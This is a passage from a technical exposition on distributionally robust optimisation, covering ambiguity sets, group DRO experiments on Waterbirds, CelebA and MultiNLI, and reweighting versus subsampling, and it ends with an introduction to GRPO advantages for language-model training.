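where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. The choice $f(w)=w\ln w$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and $f(w)=(w-1)^2$ gives the $\chi^2$ divergence. Both are infinite if $Q$ contains anything that never occurs under $P$. Around a training set of $n$ examples with losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$, finding the worst distribution therefore means finding the worst weights:

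$$\max_{w}\ \frac1n\sum_i w_i\ell_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1n\sum_i f(w_i)\le r,\quad \frac1n\sum_i w_i=1,\quad w_i\ge 0.$$

Researchers often describe this as a game in which an adversary chooses the weights and the learner then tries to lower the weighted loss.

Suppose that 10% of cases have a loss of 2 and the rest a loss of 0.2, for a mean of 0.38. With the $\chi^2$ divergence and a radius of 0.25, the adversary can raise the share of hard cases from 10% to 25%, which raises the expected loss to 0.65. A short calculation gives the general rule. The increase in expected loss is the average of $(w-1)$ times the loss's deviation from its mean, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most $\sqrt r$ times the standard deviation of the loss:

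$$\max_{D_{\chi^2}(Q,P)\le r}\mathbb E_Q[\ell]\ \le\ \mathbb E_P[\ell]+\sqrt{r}\,\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}_P(\ell)}.$$

In the example, the standard deviation is 0.54, and $0.38+0.5\times0.54=0.65$, so the bound is exact. Kuhn and colleagues show that, for bounded losses and small radii, almost the same formula holds for any sufficiently smooth f-divergence after rescaling $f$. So with a small radius, this kind of DRO favours models whose losses vary little between examples.

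Searching for $n$ weights at every training step would be slow. Duality replaces the search with a minimisation over two numbers, $\lambda$ and $\eta$:

$$\max_{D_f(Q,P)\le r}\mathbb E_Q[\ell]=\inf_{\lambda>0,\ \eta}\left\{\eta+\lambda r+\mathbb E_P\left[\lambda f^*\!\left(\frac{\ell-\eta}{\lambda}\right)\right]\right\},\qquad f^*(t)=\sup_{s\ge0}\,\{st-f(s)\}.$$

The number $\lambda$ acts as the price of a unit of divergence, and $\eta$ makes the weights average 1. The equality holds for reweightings of $P$ if the radius is positive and $f$ is continuous at 1. For the KL divergence, we can solve for $\eta$, which leaves

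$$\inf_{\lambda>0}\left\{\lambda r+\lambda\ln\mathbb E_P\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big]\right\}.$$

The worst weights are then proportional to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$. If $\lambda$ is 1, each hard case in the example gets about six times the weight of an easy one, so the hard tenth of the data gets 40% of the total weight.

Fidon, Ourselin and Vercauteren (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling*, used these exponential weights to train neural networks. Their algorithm stores the last loss it computed for each example and draws high-loss examples more often, which takes hardly more computation than ordinary training. When they trained a network to outline brain tumours in MRI scans, the main benefit was slightly more consistent accuracy across scans, with the interquartile range of the scores narrowing by 2% for two tumour regions.

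### The average over the worst cases

A simpler ambiguity set limits each weight to at most $1/\alpha$. The adversary then puts all the weight on the fraction $\alpha$ of cases with the highest losses. The average loss over these cases is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which also has a dual form:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell)=\min_{\tau}\left\{\tau+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E_P[\max(\ell-\tau,0)]\right\}.$$

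If $\alpha=20\%$ in the same example, the worst fifth contains all the hard cases and an equal number of easy ones, so its average loss is $(2+0.2)/2=1.1$. With $\tau=0.2$, the formula gives the same value, $0.2+5\times0.1\times1.8=1.1$.

This number bounds the expected loss of every subpopulation that makes up at least 20% of the data. To select a subpopulation with share $p$, we give its members a weight of $1/p$ and everyone else a weight of 0. If $p$ is at least 20%, no weight exceeds 5, so the subpopulation's distribution is in the ambiguity set. We don't need to know the subpopulations in advance. The bound is also tighter than the earlier one for bounded weights, which multiplies the average loss by the largest weight and gives $5\times0.38=1.9$.

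The bound does not cover smaller subpopulations, such as the hard 10%, whose loss is 2. It also tends to be pessimistic for real groups, because a fifth of patients who share a scanner or an age range will seldom be exactly the fifth with the highest losses.

### Moving the training examples

No reweighting of existing slides produces a slide with a new stain. The Wasserstein distance allows for new inputs, because it measures how far we would have to move the examples to turn one distribution into another. Kuhn and colleagues compare this to reshaping a pile of sand. The distance is the smallest possible average length of the moves:

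$$W(Q,P)=\inf\ \mathbb E\,\|z-z'\|,$$

where $z$ comes from $Q$, $z'$ comes from $P$, and the infimum is over all ways of pairing them. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary can move every example by 0.1 or one example in a hundred by 10. The dual form is

$$\max_{W(Q,P)\le r}\mathbb E_Q[\ell]=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\left\{\lambda r+\mathbb E_{z'\sim P}\Big[\sup_z\big(\ell(z)-\lambda\|z-z'\|\big)\Big]\right\}.$$

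Each example moves to the point that maximises the increase in loss minus $\lambda$ times the distance moved.

For many linear models the result is a familiar penalty. Take logistic regression with labels of $-1$ and $1$, and let the adversary move inputs but not change labels. Moving an input by a distance $d$ changes the score $\theta^\top x$ by at most $\|\theta\|d$, and the loss by no more than the score. The average move is at most $r$, so the average loss rises by at most $r\|\theta\|$. This limit is exact:

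$$\max_{W(Q,P)\le r}\mathbb E_Q[\ell]=\frac1n\sum_i\ln\big(1+e^{-y_i\theta^\top x_i}\big)+r\,\|\theta\|.$$

DRO is then ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the coefficients. With coefficients of 3 and 4 and a radius of 0.1, the penalty is 0.5.

This lets us interpret a common regularisation technique in terms of distribution shift, but the shift is a strange one. The adversary can approach the maximum only by moving fewer examples further, for instance one in 10,000 by a distance of 1,000. A new hospital would not change the data in this way, so the formula alone gives little reason to expect a norm penalty to help there.

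A stricter version limits how far each example can move. The worst-case loss is then the average of $\max_{\|z-z'\|\le r}\ell(z)$ over the training examples $z'$. This is the objective of adversarial training, which trains a network on slightly altered images chosen to increase its loss. It suits small changes to any image, but a new stain changes nearly every pixel. A radius $r$ large enough to include the new stain would probably also allow changes that make the tissue unrecognisable.

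### What the guarantee covers

If the target distribution lies in the ambiguity set, its risk is at most the largest risk in the set. This holds without any further assumption about how the target's labels relate to the source's. The table shows what each ambiguity set can include.

| Ambiguity set | What the adversary does | Shifts it can cover | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL or $\chi^2$ ball | Reweights examples, within an overall budget | New frequencies of classes, patients or stains already in the data | Inputs that never occur in training |
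| CVaR at level $\alpha$ | Reweights examples, with no weight above $1/\alpha$ | Any subpopulation with a share of at least $\alpha$ | Smaller subpopulations and new inputs |
| Wasserstein ball | Moves examples | Small changes to many inputs or large changes to a few | Large changes to all inputs, unless the set also admits implausible ones |

The first two sets also cover some posterior drift, because the weights apply to input-label pairs. For example, if pathologists in the training data disagree about a certain kind of patch, the adversary can make one of the two labels more common.

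The guarantee covers the loss used in training, and a bound on that loss may imply little about accuracy. With two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, every misclassified case has a loss of at least $\ln2\approx0.69$, so a classifier that is always wrong can still have a worst-case loss of 1.1. The guarantee also needs an allowance for sampling error, because the learner builds the set around a finite sample rather than the true source distribution. Because the guarantee only limits how badly the chosen model can do, DRO may still do no better than ERM on the target.

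### When the robust classifier is the ordinary one

*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) proved that minimising the worst-case error rate over an f-divergence ball leads to the same classifier as minimising the ordinary error rate.

The proof uses the fact that the 0-1 loss has only two values, 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct prediction. Suppose the adversary gives the misclassified examples different weights. Replacing these weights with their average leaves the weighted error unchanged and, because $f$ is convex, cannot increase the divergence. The same is true of the correctly classified examples. The adversary therefore needs only one weight for mistakes and one for correct predictions. If the ordinary error rate is $e$, the worst-case error rate is the largest $q$ that satisfies

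$$e\,f\!\left(\frac qe\right)+(1-e)\,f\!\left(\frac{1-q}{1-e}\right)\le r.$$

This condition does not depend on which examples the classifier gets wrong. For the $\chi^2$ divergence with a radius of 0.25, an ordinary error rate of 10% always becomes a worst-case rate of 25%, and 20% always becomes 40%. A classifier with a lower ordinary error rate therefore also has a lower worst-case error rate, unless both worst cases are 100%. So choosing training settings by their worst-case error on validation data gives the same settings as choosing them by ordinary error.

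In practice, classifiers learn by minimising a smoother loss, such as cross-entropy, and Hu and colleagues prove two further results for such losses. If the learner knows the true training distribution and can use any function, robust training still has a solution that predicts the most probable label under that distribution, as ERM does. With limited data and a restricted model, the two methods can give different classifiers. But for models with a single output, any point where robust training can settle is also a point where ERM could settle with a steeper loss, meaning one that reacts more strongly to large errors, as the exponential loss does compared with the logistic loss. There is no particular reason to expect a steeper loss to reduce mistakes in a new place.

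Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained linear classifiers on eight datasets, with a KL radius of 0.5. On fresh data from the same distribution, robust training had a higher error rate than ERM on all eight, including a satellite-image dataset (30.8% against 25.2% for ERM) and handwritten digits (11.5% against 10.0%). By the theorem, its error rate was also higher under the worst reweighting, the case it was meant to protect against.

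The theorem depends on the adversary's freedom to weight each example separately. It does not apply if the adversary can only change the shares of predefined groups, a restriction that Hu and colleagues propose as a remedy. It also does not cover Wasserstein balls, because there the adversary can move examples, and two classifiers with the same error rate can differ in how many correctly classified examples lie close enough to the boundary for a small move to make them errors. In regression, where training and testing often use the same loss, a robust model can have a lower worst-case loss than the ordinary one.

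### Mislabelled examples

A steeper loss makes training more sensitive to outliers, which Hu and colleagues suggest is one reason for the poor results of robust training. Suppose that 2% of the training labels are wrong and that a good model assigns 95% probability to the correct class on every example. Its cross-entropy loss is about 0.05 on correctly labelled examples and 3.0 on mislabelled ones. The wrong labels account for 54% of the average loss over all the data, but 94% of the average over the worst tenth, which is what CVaR training at the 10% level minimises. Such training would therefore mostly push the model to fit the wrong labels.

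The learner could discard the few examples with the highest losses before it searches for the worst case. This would remove many wrong labels, but it could also remove patients with a rare form of the disease, whose losses may be just as high. Losses alone are not enough to distinguish these patients from labelling errors, so someone has to check the labels or know more about the cases.

### The cost of a large set

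An ambiguity set that contains the shift we expect usually also contains worse ones. Suppose half the training patches contain tumour and we want protection against that share falling to 10% or rising to 90%. Either change weights one class by 0.2 and the other by 1.8, which corresponds to a $\chi^2$ divergence of 0.64. If a classifier mislabels 10% of each class, its error rate is 10% whatever the class frequencies are. But the ball of radius 0.64 also contains a distribution that gives every misclassified patch a weight of 3.4, which raises the error rate to 34%. Training has to guard against that distribution too, although no change in class frequencies could produce it.

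Very large sets of distributions can make the data irrelevant. Kuhn and colleagues describe an investor who wants protection against every distribution of returns in a Wasserstein ball. As the ball's radius grows towards infinity, the best strategy is to divide the money equally among all assets, whatever their past returns.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, derive a bound that shows this trade-off for a particular target. It assumes that the data and the loss are bounded and that moving an example by one unit changes the loss by at most $L$. For ERM, the part of the bound that depends on the shift is $L\,W(P_S,P_T)$. For DRO it is

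$$L\cdot\inf_{W(Q,P_S)\le r}W(Q,P_T)\ +\ \Lambda_r.$$

The first term is proportional to the distance from the target to the nearest distribution in the ball, so it is zero once the ball contains the target. The second term, $\Lambda_r$, is the worst-case loss in the ball minus the ordinary loss, both measured for the model that is best on the source. It grows with the radius.

Li and colleagues compare DRO with robust satisficing, which Long and co-authors proposed in 2023 and which does not use an ambiguity set. The user chooses an acceptable training loss $\tau$, somewhat above the lowest achievable one. The method then looks for the model with the smallest $k$ such that, for every distribution $Q$,

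$$R_Q(h)\ \le\ \tau+k\,W(Q,\hat P),$$

where $\hat P$ is the training sample. A small $k$ means that the loss rises slowly as the data move away from the sample. In the bound for robust satisficing, $k$ replaces $L$, and the extra training loss that the user accepts replaces $\Lambda_r$.

One of their examples can be solved exactly. The learner chooses a number $x$ between 0 and 1, and its loss is $|1-xz|$. In the source, $z$ is always 1. The worst-case loss over a ball of radius $r$ is $(1-x)+rx$, so DRO gives $x=1$ if $r<1$ and $x=0$ if $r>1$. ERM gives $x=1$, and robust satisficing with an extra allowance of 0.6 gives $x=0.4$. The table gives the loss for several targets.

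| Value of $z$ in the target | ERM, and DRO with $r<1$ | DRO with $r>1$ | Robust satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 1.4 |

DRO with a small radius gives no protection here because it makes the same choice as ERM. With a large radius, its loss is 1 on every target, even when there is no shift. The DRO bound in this example equals the larger of the shift size and the radius, so it is never lower than the ERM bound. The general bounds therefore describe the tradeoff in choosing a radius but do not prove that DRO will do better than ERM.

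### Choosing the radius

Theorists often choose the radius to protect against sampling error. For a Wasserstein ball to contain the true source distribution with high probability, its radius must shrink no faster than about $n^{-1/d}$ for $d>2$ features. With ten features, halving the radius takes about a thousand times as much data. For linear models, a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ is enough to protect against sampling error, and halving it takes only four times as much data. All these radii approach zero as the sample grows, so a model trained with them on a very large sample has almost no protection against a real shift.

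Protection against shift requires a radius that does not shrink as the sample grows, and choosing that radius requires knowledge about the target. For CVaR, that knowledge can be the share of the smallest subpopulation that matters to the user. For a Wasserstein ball, it might be the size of past shifts. Held-out source data can show how much each radius reduces accuracy on the source distribution, but not whether the target lies inside the ball.

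Li and colleagues studied cases where the user knows either the size of the shift or its direction. If the size is known, DRO can use it as the radius, so the ball contains the target distribution. For robust satisficing, they set $\tau$ to the ERM solution's highest possible loss in the same ball. The extra loss due to robustness is then nearly equal in the two bounds in large samples, but the bound for robust satisficing still has a term that grows with the shift, which favours DRO.

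They tested this with a shopkeeper who stocks two products. Average demand is 50 for each, a leftover unit costs 1, and a missing unit costs 3 for one product and 5 for the other. They simulated 500 shifts in random directions at each of several sizes. DRO generally had lower losses than robust satisficing, which did worse than ERM overall. DRO's advantage over ERM came mainly from shifts that raised demand for the product whose shortages cost more.

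In these simulations, the set contained only shifts in average demand. An unrestricted Wasserstein ball would have led DRO to the same stock levels as ERM, because the adversary could have moved a few cases to extremely high demand. Each further missing unit there costs the same at any stock level, so the penalty would have been the same for every decision.

If the user knows only the direction of the shift, they have to guess its size. Robust satisficing has the smaller shift term in its bound when the guess is low enough. For example, if $k$ is 40% of $L$, the guess must be at most 60% of the true size. If the guess is too high, the DRO ball contains the target but also many distributions in other directions, and neither method's bound is always lower.

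In a second simulation, ten stores order stock before they know the demand, and can later move goods between stores or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. When the planner had greatly underestimated the rise in demand, robust satisficing had the lowest total cost. When the planner had overestimated it and early orders cost only 5 per unit, the DRO plan bought so much stock that its total cost was substantially higher than that of ERM or robust satisficing. Its later costs were already close to zero, so the extra stock saved almost nothing. When early orders cost 20 per unit, the DRO plan ordered less and could be cheaper than robust satisficing.

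### Learning the set from data

Another way to limit over-caution is to exclude implausible distributions from the ambiguity set. Anchor regression allows shifts only in directions that an outside variable has already produced. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2025) uses a diffusion model, a generative network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data. The ambiguity set contains every distribution that the diffusion model can generate while its training loss on the original data stays below a budget $\varepsilon$.

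The training loss limits the KL divergence between the original and generated distributions, up to some approximation error, with the two in the opposite order from the usual KL ball. In this order, the divergence can stay finite when the generated data include new inputs, but it becomes infinite if they leave out something that occurs in the original data. The set can therefore include distributions with new inputs, as a Wasserstein ball can, but the diffusion model still has to fit the original data.

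Training alternates between two steps. The algorithm first adjusts the diffusion model so that its data raise the predictor's loss, with a penalty that increases whenever the diffusion model exceeds its budget. It then trains the predictor on a dataset generated by this model.

Wen and Yang tested the method on renewable-energy prediction, using electricity data from different regions and years than the training data. The table gives the mean squared error.

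| Training method | Average over test datasets | Worst test dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0450 | 0.0946 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.0342 | 0.0879 |
| KL DRO | 0.0288 | 0.0831 |
| Diffusion-based DRO | 0.0163 | 0.0509 |

Compared with ordinary training, the diffusion-based set reduced the average error by 64% and the error on the worst dataset by 46%. KL DRO reduced them by 36% and 12%. KL DRO's improvement does not contradict the theorem by Hu and colleagues, which concerns error rates and so does not apply to this regression task.

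These results come from a single type of data, and the method's guarantee is weaker than those for the simpler sets. Wen and Yang prove that training approaches a locally good solution, which may not be the best one. The search for the worst distribution is also approximate. If it misses the worst case, it underestimates the maximum loss, and the loss on the target could exceed that estimate even if the target is in the set.

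## When does training on the worst-off group help?

Group DRO avoids many implausible distributions by letting the adversary change only how common certain predefined groups are. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to large neural networks and built Waterbirds, a dataset that became a standard test. It puts photographed birds on new backgrounds, and the model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The background matches the bird in 95% of these images, but a model that uses only the background misclassifies every waterbird on land.

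### The algorithm

Group DRO minimises the highest average loss of any group, which also limits the loss on every mixture of the groups. On Waterbirds, this guarantee therefore covers even a test set of only waterbirds on land, but not birds in front of a city skyline or waterbirds on land that look different from those in training.

An earlier algorithm trained on whichever group had the highest loss at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable. Theirs gives each group $g$ a weight $q_g$ and changes the weights gradually. Let $\ell_g$ be the current average loss in group $g$, which the algorithm estimates from small batches, and $\theta$ the model's parameters. Training alternates between two updates:

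$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta_q\ell_g}}{\sum_k q_k\,e^{\eta_q\ell_k}},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\sum_g q_g\nabla_\theta\ell_g.$$

The first update, with step size $\eta_q$, shifts weight towards groups with high losses, and the second is an ordinary gradient step on the weighted loss, with step size $\eta_\theta$. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 0.2 and 1.2, and $\eta_q$ is 0.1. After 20 steps, the weights are 12% and 88%. In real training, the second group's loss would fall as its weight grew, and the weights would stop changing once the two losses were equal.

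For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the expected gap to the lowest possible worst-group loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps. This proof does not apply to neural networks, whose losses are non-convex. Training on the worst-off group takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. It requires each training example's group label, but the finished model can make predictions without group labels.

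### Results on three datasets

Sagawa and colleagues also used two existing datasets. In CelebA, the model decides whether a celebrity in a photo has blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never". The smallest group consists of the 1,521 pairs, out of 206,175, that contain such a word even though the second sentence follows from the first.

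The table compares ERM, group DRO and upweighting, which draws training examples from every group equally often. All figures are accuracies in per cent, with settings tuned on validation data.

| Dataset | ERM, worst group | Upweighting, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | ERM, average | Group DRO, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 | 97.0 | 93.5 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 | 94.9 | 92.9 |
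| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 81.4 |

Compared with ERM, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Upweighting achieved most of the gain on the two image datasets but did worse than ERM on MultiNLI.

Group DRO needed strong regularisation or early stopping to achieve these gains. With the usual settings and long training, both ERM and group DRO correctly classified at least 99% of the training examples in every group. On CelebA, both had a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1%, and on MultiNLI group DRO led by less than a point. Once every training loss is close to zero, the highest group loss is too, so group DRO has almost nothing left to improve. A network can reach near-zero training loss by using the background to classify most birds and memorising the 56 waterbirds on land. It will then misclassify many new waterbirds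 on land.

A strong penalty on the size of the weights makes such memorisation harder. For CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues raised the usual penalty a thousandfold, and neither method could then fit all the training data. ERM classified only 40.4% of the worst group's training examples correctly, while group DRO classified 93.4% correctly. On test data, worst-group accuracy was 37.8% for ERM and 86.7% for group DRO. Early stopping had a similar effect, and it also worked on MultiNLI, where a stronger penalty did not help.

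Small groups still lost more accuracy between training and testing. With the stronger penalty, the drop on Waterbirds was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group with $n_g$ examples before taking the maximum. With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 for the smallest group, waterbirds on land, and 0.03 for the largest, landbirds on land, so training has to fit the smallest group more closely. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

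### Why weights can stop mattering

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that a wide class of reweighting methods, including group DRO, can end up with the same model as ERM. Consider a linear model with more coefficients than training examples. With squared loss, each training step is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\sum_i q_i\,(\theta^\top x_i-y_i)\,x_i,$$

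where $q_i$ is the weight of example $i$. Whatever the weights are, the total change in $\theta$ is a combination of the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits every label. All methods that reach zero training loss from the same starting point therefore arrive at the same coefficients.

For instance, take a model with two coefficients that start at zero, and one training example with inputs 1 and 1 and target 1. Each step changes both coefficients equally, so both end at 0.5. Giving the example ten times the weight only gets them there faster.

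For linear classifiers with logistic loss, Zhai and colleagues prove that training converges to the same decision boundary, the one furthest from the nearest training examples, however the examples are weighted, as long as each example's weight settles at a positive value. They extend the result for squared loss to very wide neural networks, where the difference from ERM shrinks as the width grows. A weak penalty on the model's parameters does not help much: if the training loss still falls below $\varepsilon$, predictions differ from those of ERM by an amount of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$. The penalty has to be strong enough to make the training fit noticeably worse, as it was in the experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA.

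These theorems assume that training continues indefinitely, and real networks may be too narrow for them to apply. On Waterbirds, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% and ERM reached 60.0%, although both fitted the training data perfectly. Reweighting can therefore still make a difference in a network that fits its training data perfectly, though it made little difference on the other two datasets.

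### Smaller, balanced training sets

Removing examples can change the final model even without regularisation, because the removed examples no longer constrain it. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues tested balanced subsampling in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021). This method reduces every group to the size of the smallest and then trains with ERM. On Waterbirds, this leaves 224 of the 4,795 images.

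For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and chose the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent. CivilComments, the fourth dataset, contains online comments that the model must classify as toxic or not. Its groups are based partly on whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
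|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Balanced subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Except on MultiNLI, the differences between balanced subsampling and group DRO are too small to favour either. Subsampling took about an eighth as long as group DRO per pass through the data. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularisation and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 10.3 points for group DRO and 1.5 for subsampling, as the theory would suggest.

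ERM did much better here than in the earlier experiments, where its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7%, probably because of the wider search over settings. Group DRO's lead on Waterbirds fell from 28 points to less than two, so much of the original gain did not depend on the worst-case objective.

MultiNLI is the best evidence that the objective can matter. Only about 7% of its training pairs contain one of the negation words, so a model that relied on them alone would do badly. Balancing the groups removes the spurious correlation but discards more than 95% of the data. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that group DRO does better because it can correct a mild spurious correlation without losing as much information.

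*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data can help a linear classifier when the noise is heavy-tailed (extreme values are fairly common). The classifier's boundary depends on the examples nearest to it, and a large group usually has more extreme examples, which push the boundary towards a small group. When the groups are the same size, their extreme examples push the boundary about equally.

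The benefit comes from balancing the groups. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) reports worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 44.7% with a random subset of the training data and 89.0% with a random group-balanced subset. On MultiNLI, the figures were 32.5% and 62.3%.

### Retraining only the last layer

Balancing only the data used to train the last layer may be enough. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network with ERM on Waterbirds images in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

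Deep feature reweighting keeps the features of an ERM network but replaces its last layer with one fitted to a small held-out set containing equally many examples from each group. Its worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds (compared with 91.4% in group DRO's published results), 88.3% on CelebA (88.9%), 74.7% on MultiNLI (77.7%) and 70.1% on CivilComments (69.9%). It therefore came close to group DRO without group labels for the main training set, though it was three points behind on MultiNLI.

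A new last layer can't use information that the features lack. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested images with an easy digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the vehicle perfectly in training, they could not recover the vehicle reliably from the features. A new last layer also wasn't enough to make a standard image network rely mainly on shape. On images whose shape and texture suggest different objects, it raised the share of shape-based decisions from 21% to 34%. The share was 81% after training the whole network on images with altered textures.

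The balanced examples have to teach the network to use the right feature as well as to ignore the wrong one. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) derives, for a simple model with bell-shaped clusters, that worst-group error depends both on how much the classifier uses the spurious feature and on how well it uses the relevant one. For example, a network that ignores the background will still do poorly if it can hardly recognise the birds.

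### When nobody has labelled the groups

Many datasets don't include the group each example belongs to. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a model's mistakes as a substitute. They train a first model briefly with ERM and note which training examples it gets wrong. They then train a second model on the same data, with those examples repeated several times. If the first model relied on the background, most of its mistakes should be on birds shown against the less common background for their type.

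Across four datasets, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points and closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. But when Idrissi and colleagues tuned both Just Train Twice and ERM themselves, Just Train Twice averaged 74.1% and ERM 73.5%. Giving each class equal weight, which also needs no group labels in training, reached 76.2%.

Difficult examples do not always belong to the small groups. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection*, training on the hardest examples, as measured by a common difficulty score, gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.6% on coloured digits, compared with 0% for random selection. The same method gave 31.9% on Waterbirds, worse than random selection, and only 3.2% on MultiNLI. Mislabelled examples and ambiguous sentences are also difficult, and training on them does little to correct a spurious correlation.

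Other methods extend the same idea. Correct-n-Contrast also uses a first model's mistakes, but trains the second model to produce similar features for images of the same class in different groups. Spread Spurious Attribute trains a model to predict group membership using a small set of examples with group labels, then uses its predictions to label the training data. In Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison, both methods reached worst-group accuracies of about 89% on Waterbirds and CelebA, similar to group DRO on CelebA. *Elastic Representation* (2025) describes a method that needs no group information in training.

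Methods that avoid group labels in training often still need them in validation. Just Train Twice requires choosing how long to train the first model and how many times to repeat the examples it misclassifies when training the second. Liu and colleagues chose both by worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, the average worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice fell by 19.7 points. Group DRO's fell by 14.9 points to 65.6%, below the 73.5% that ERM reached with group labels in validation, so in these experiments group labels helped more in choosing a model than in training it.

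Kirichenko and colleagues recommend that anyone with a labelled validation set also use it to train the model. This still requires enough examples from the smallest groups. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* found validation unreliable with very few such examples. It also tried to find the groups automatically by clustering explanations of the model's decisions, but the clustering struggled with complex features and severe imbalance. The most consistent improvement came instead from adding altered copies of training images to break the spurious correlation.

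### Which kinds of group shift benefit

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training more than 10,000 models. Their main comparison withheld all information about attributes such as the background, so group DRO could use only the classes as groups. Average worst-group accuracy was 59.9% for ERM, 64.5% for group DRO, 64.3% for sampling each class equally often and 66.2% for deep feature reweighting. Again, most of the improvement did not require a worst-case objective.

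The benefit depended on the kind of shift. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy, in points relative to ERM, when Yang and colleagues balanced the data only for the features or only for the final classifier.

| Main problem in the training data | Balanced features | Balanced classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation between an attribute and the class | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Some classes are rare | −0.2 | +11.9 |
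| Some attributes are rare | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Some attributes in the test data are missing | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Adjusting the classifier helps when the features are good but the classifier uses them badly. If an attribute is rare in the training data, the network may have too few examples to learn good features for it. If the attribute is absent, as is often true of a new hospital, no mixture of the training groups contains it, so the target distribution lies outside group DRO's ambiguity set.

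Yang and colleagues also found a partial substitute for group labels in validation. Across six datasets, stopping training when worst-class accuracy was highest gave a worst-group accuracy 1.8 points lower than choosing the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on the test data. Using overall accuracy instead gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points lower. The substitute works well when the worst group belongs to a rare class, like the blond men in CelebA, but it can fail when the classes are equally common. Suppose 5% of each class belongs to a small group. A model that is always wrong about these examples and always right about the others has a worst-class accuracy of 95%, so it would be chosen over a model that is right 94% of the time in every group.

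A higher worst-group accuracy can mean more false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a model finds 60 of them but also flags 45 healthy people. After rebalancing, it finds 90 but flags 180 healthy people. Its worst-group accuracy rises from 60% (on ill patients) to 80% (now on healthy people), but the share of flagged patients who are actually ill falls from 57% to 33%. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision in the worst class. Whether rebalancing is worthwhile therefore depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

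### Difficulty groups in language-model training

Language models now learn to reason partly through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each problem and gives each answer an advantage

$$A=\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $r$ over the sampled answers. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If one of four answers is correct, its advantage is about 1.7 and each of the others has −0.6. The "group" in the method's name is this set of answers to one problem, which has nothing to do with the groups in group DRO.

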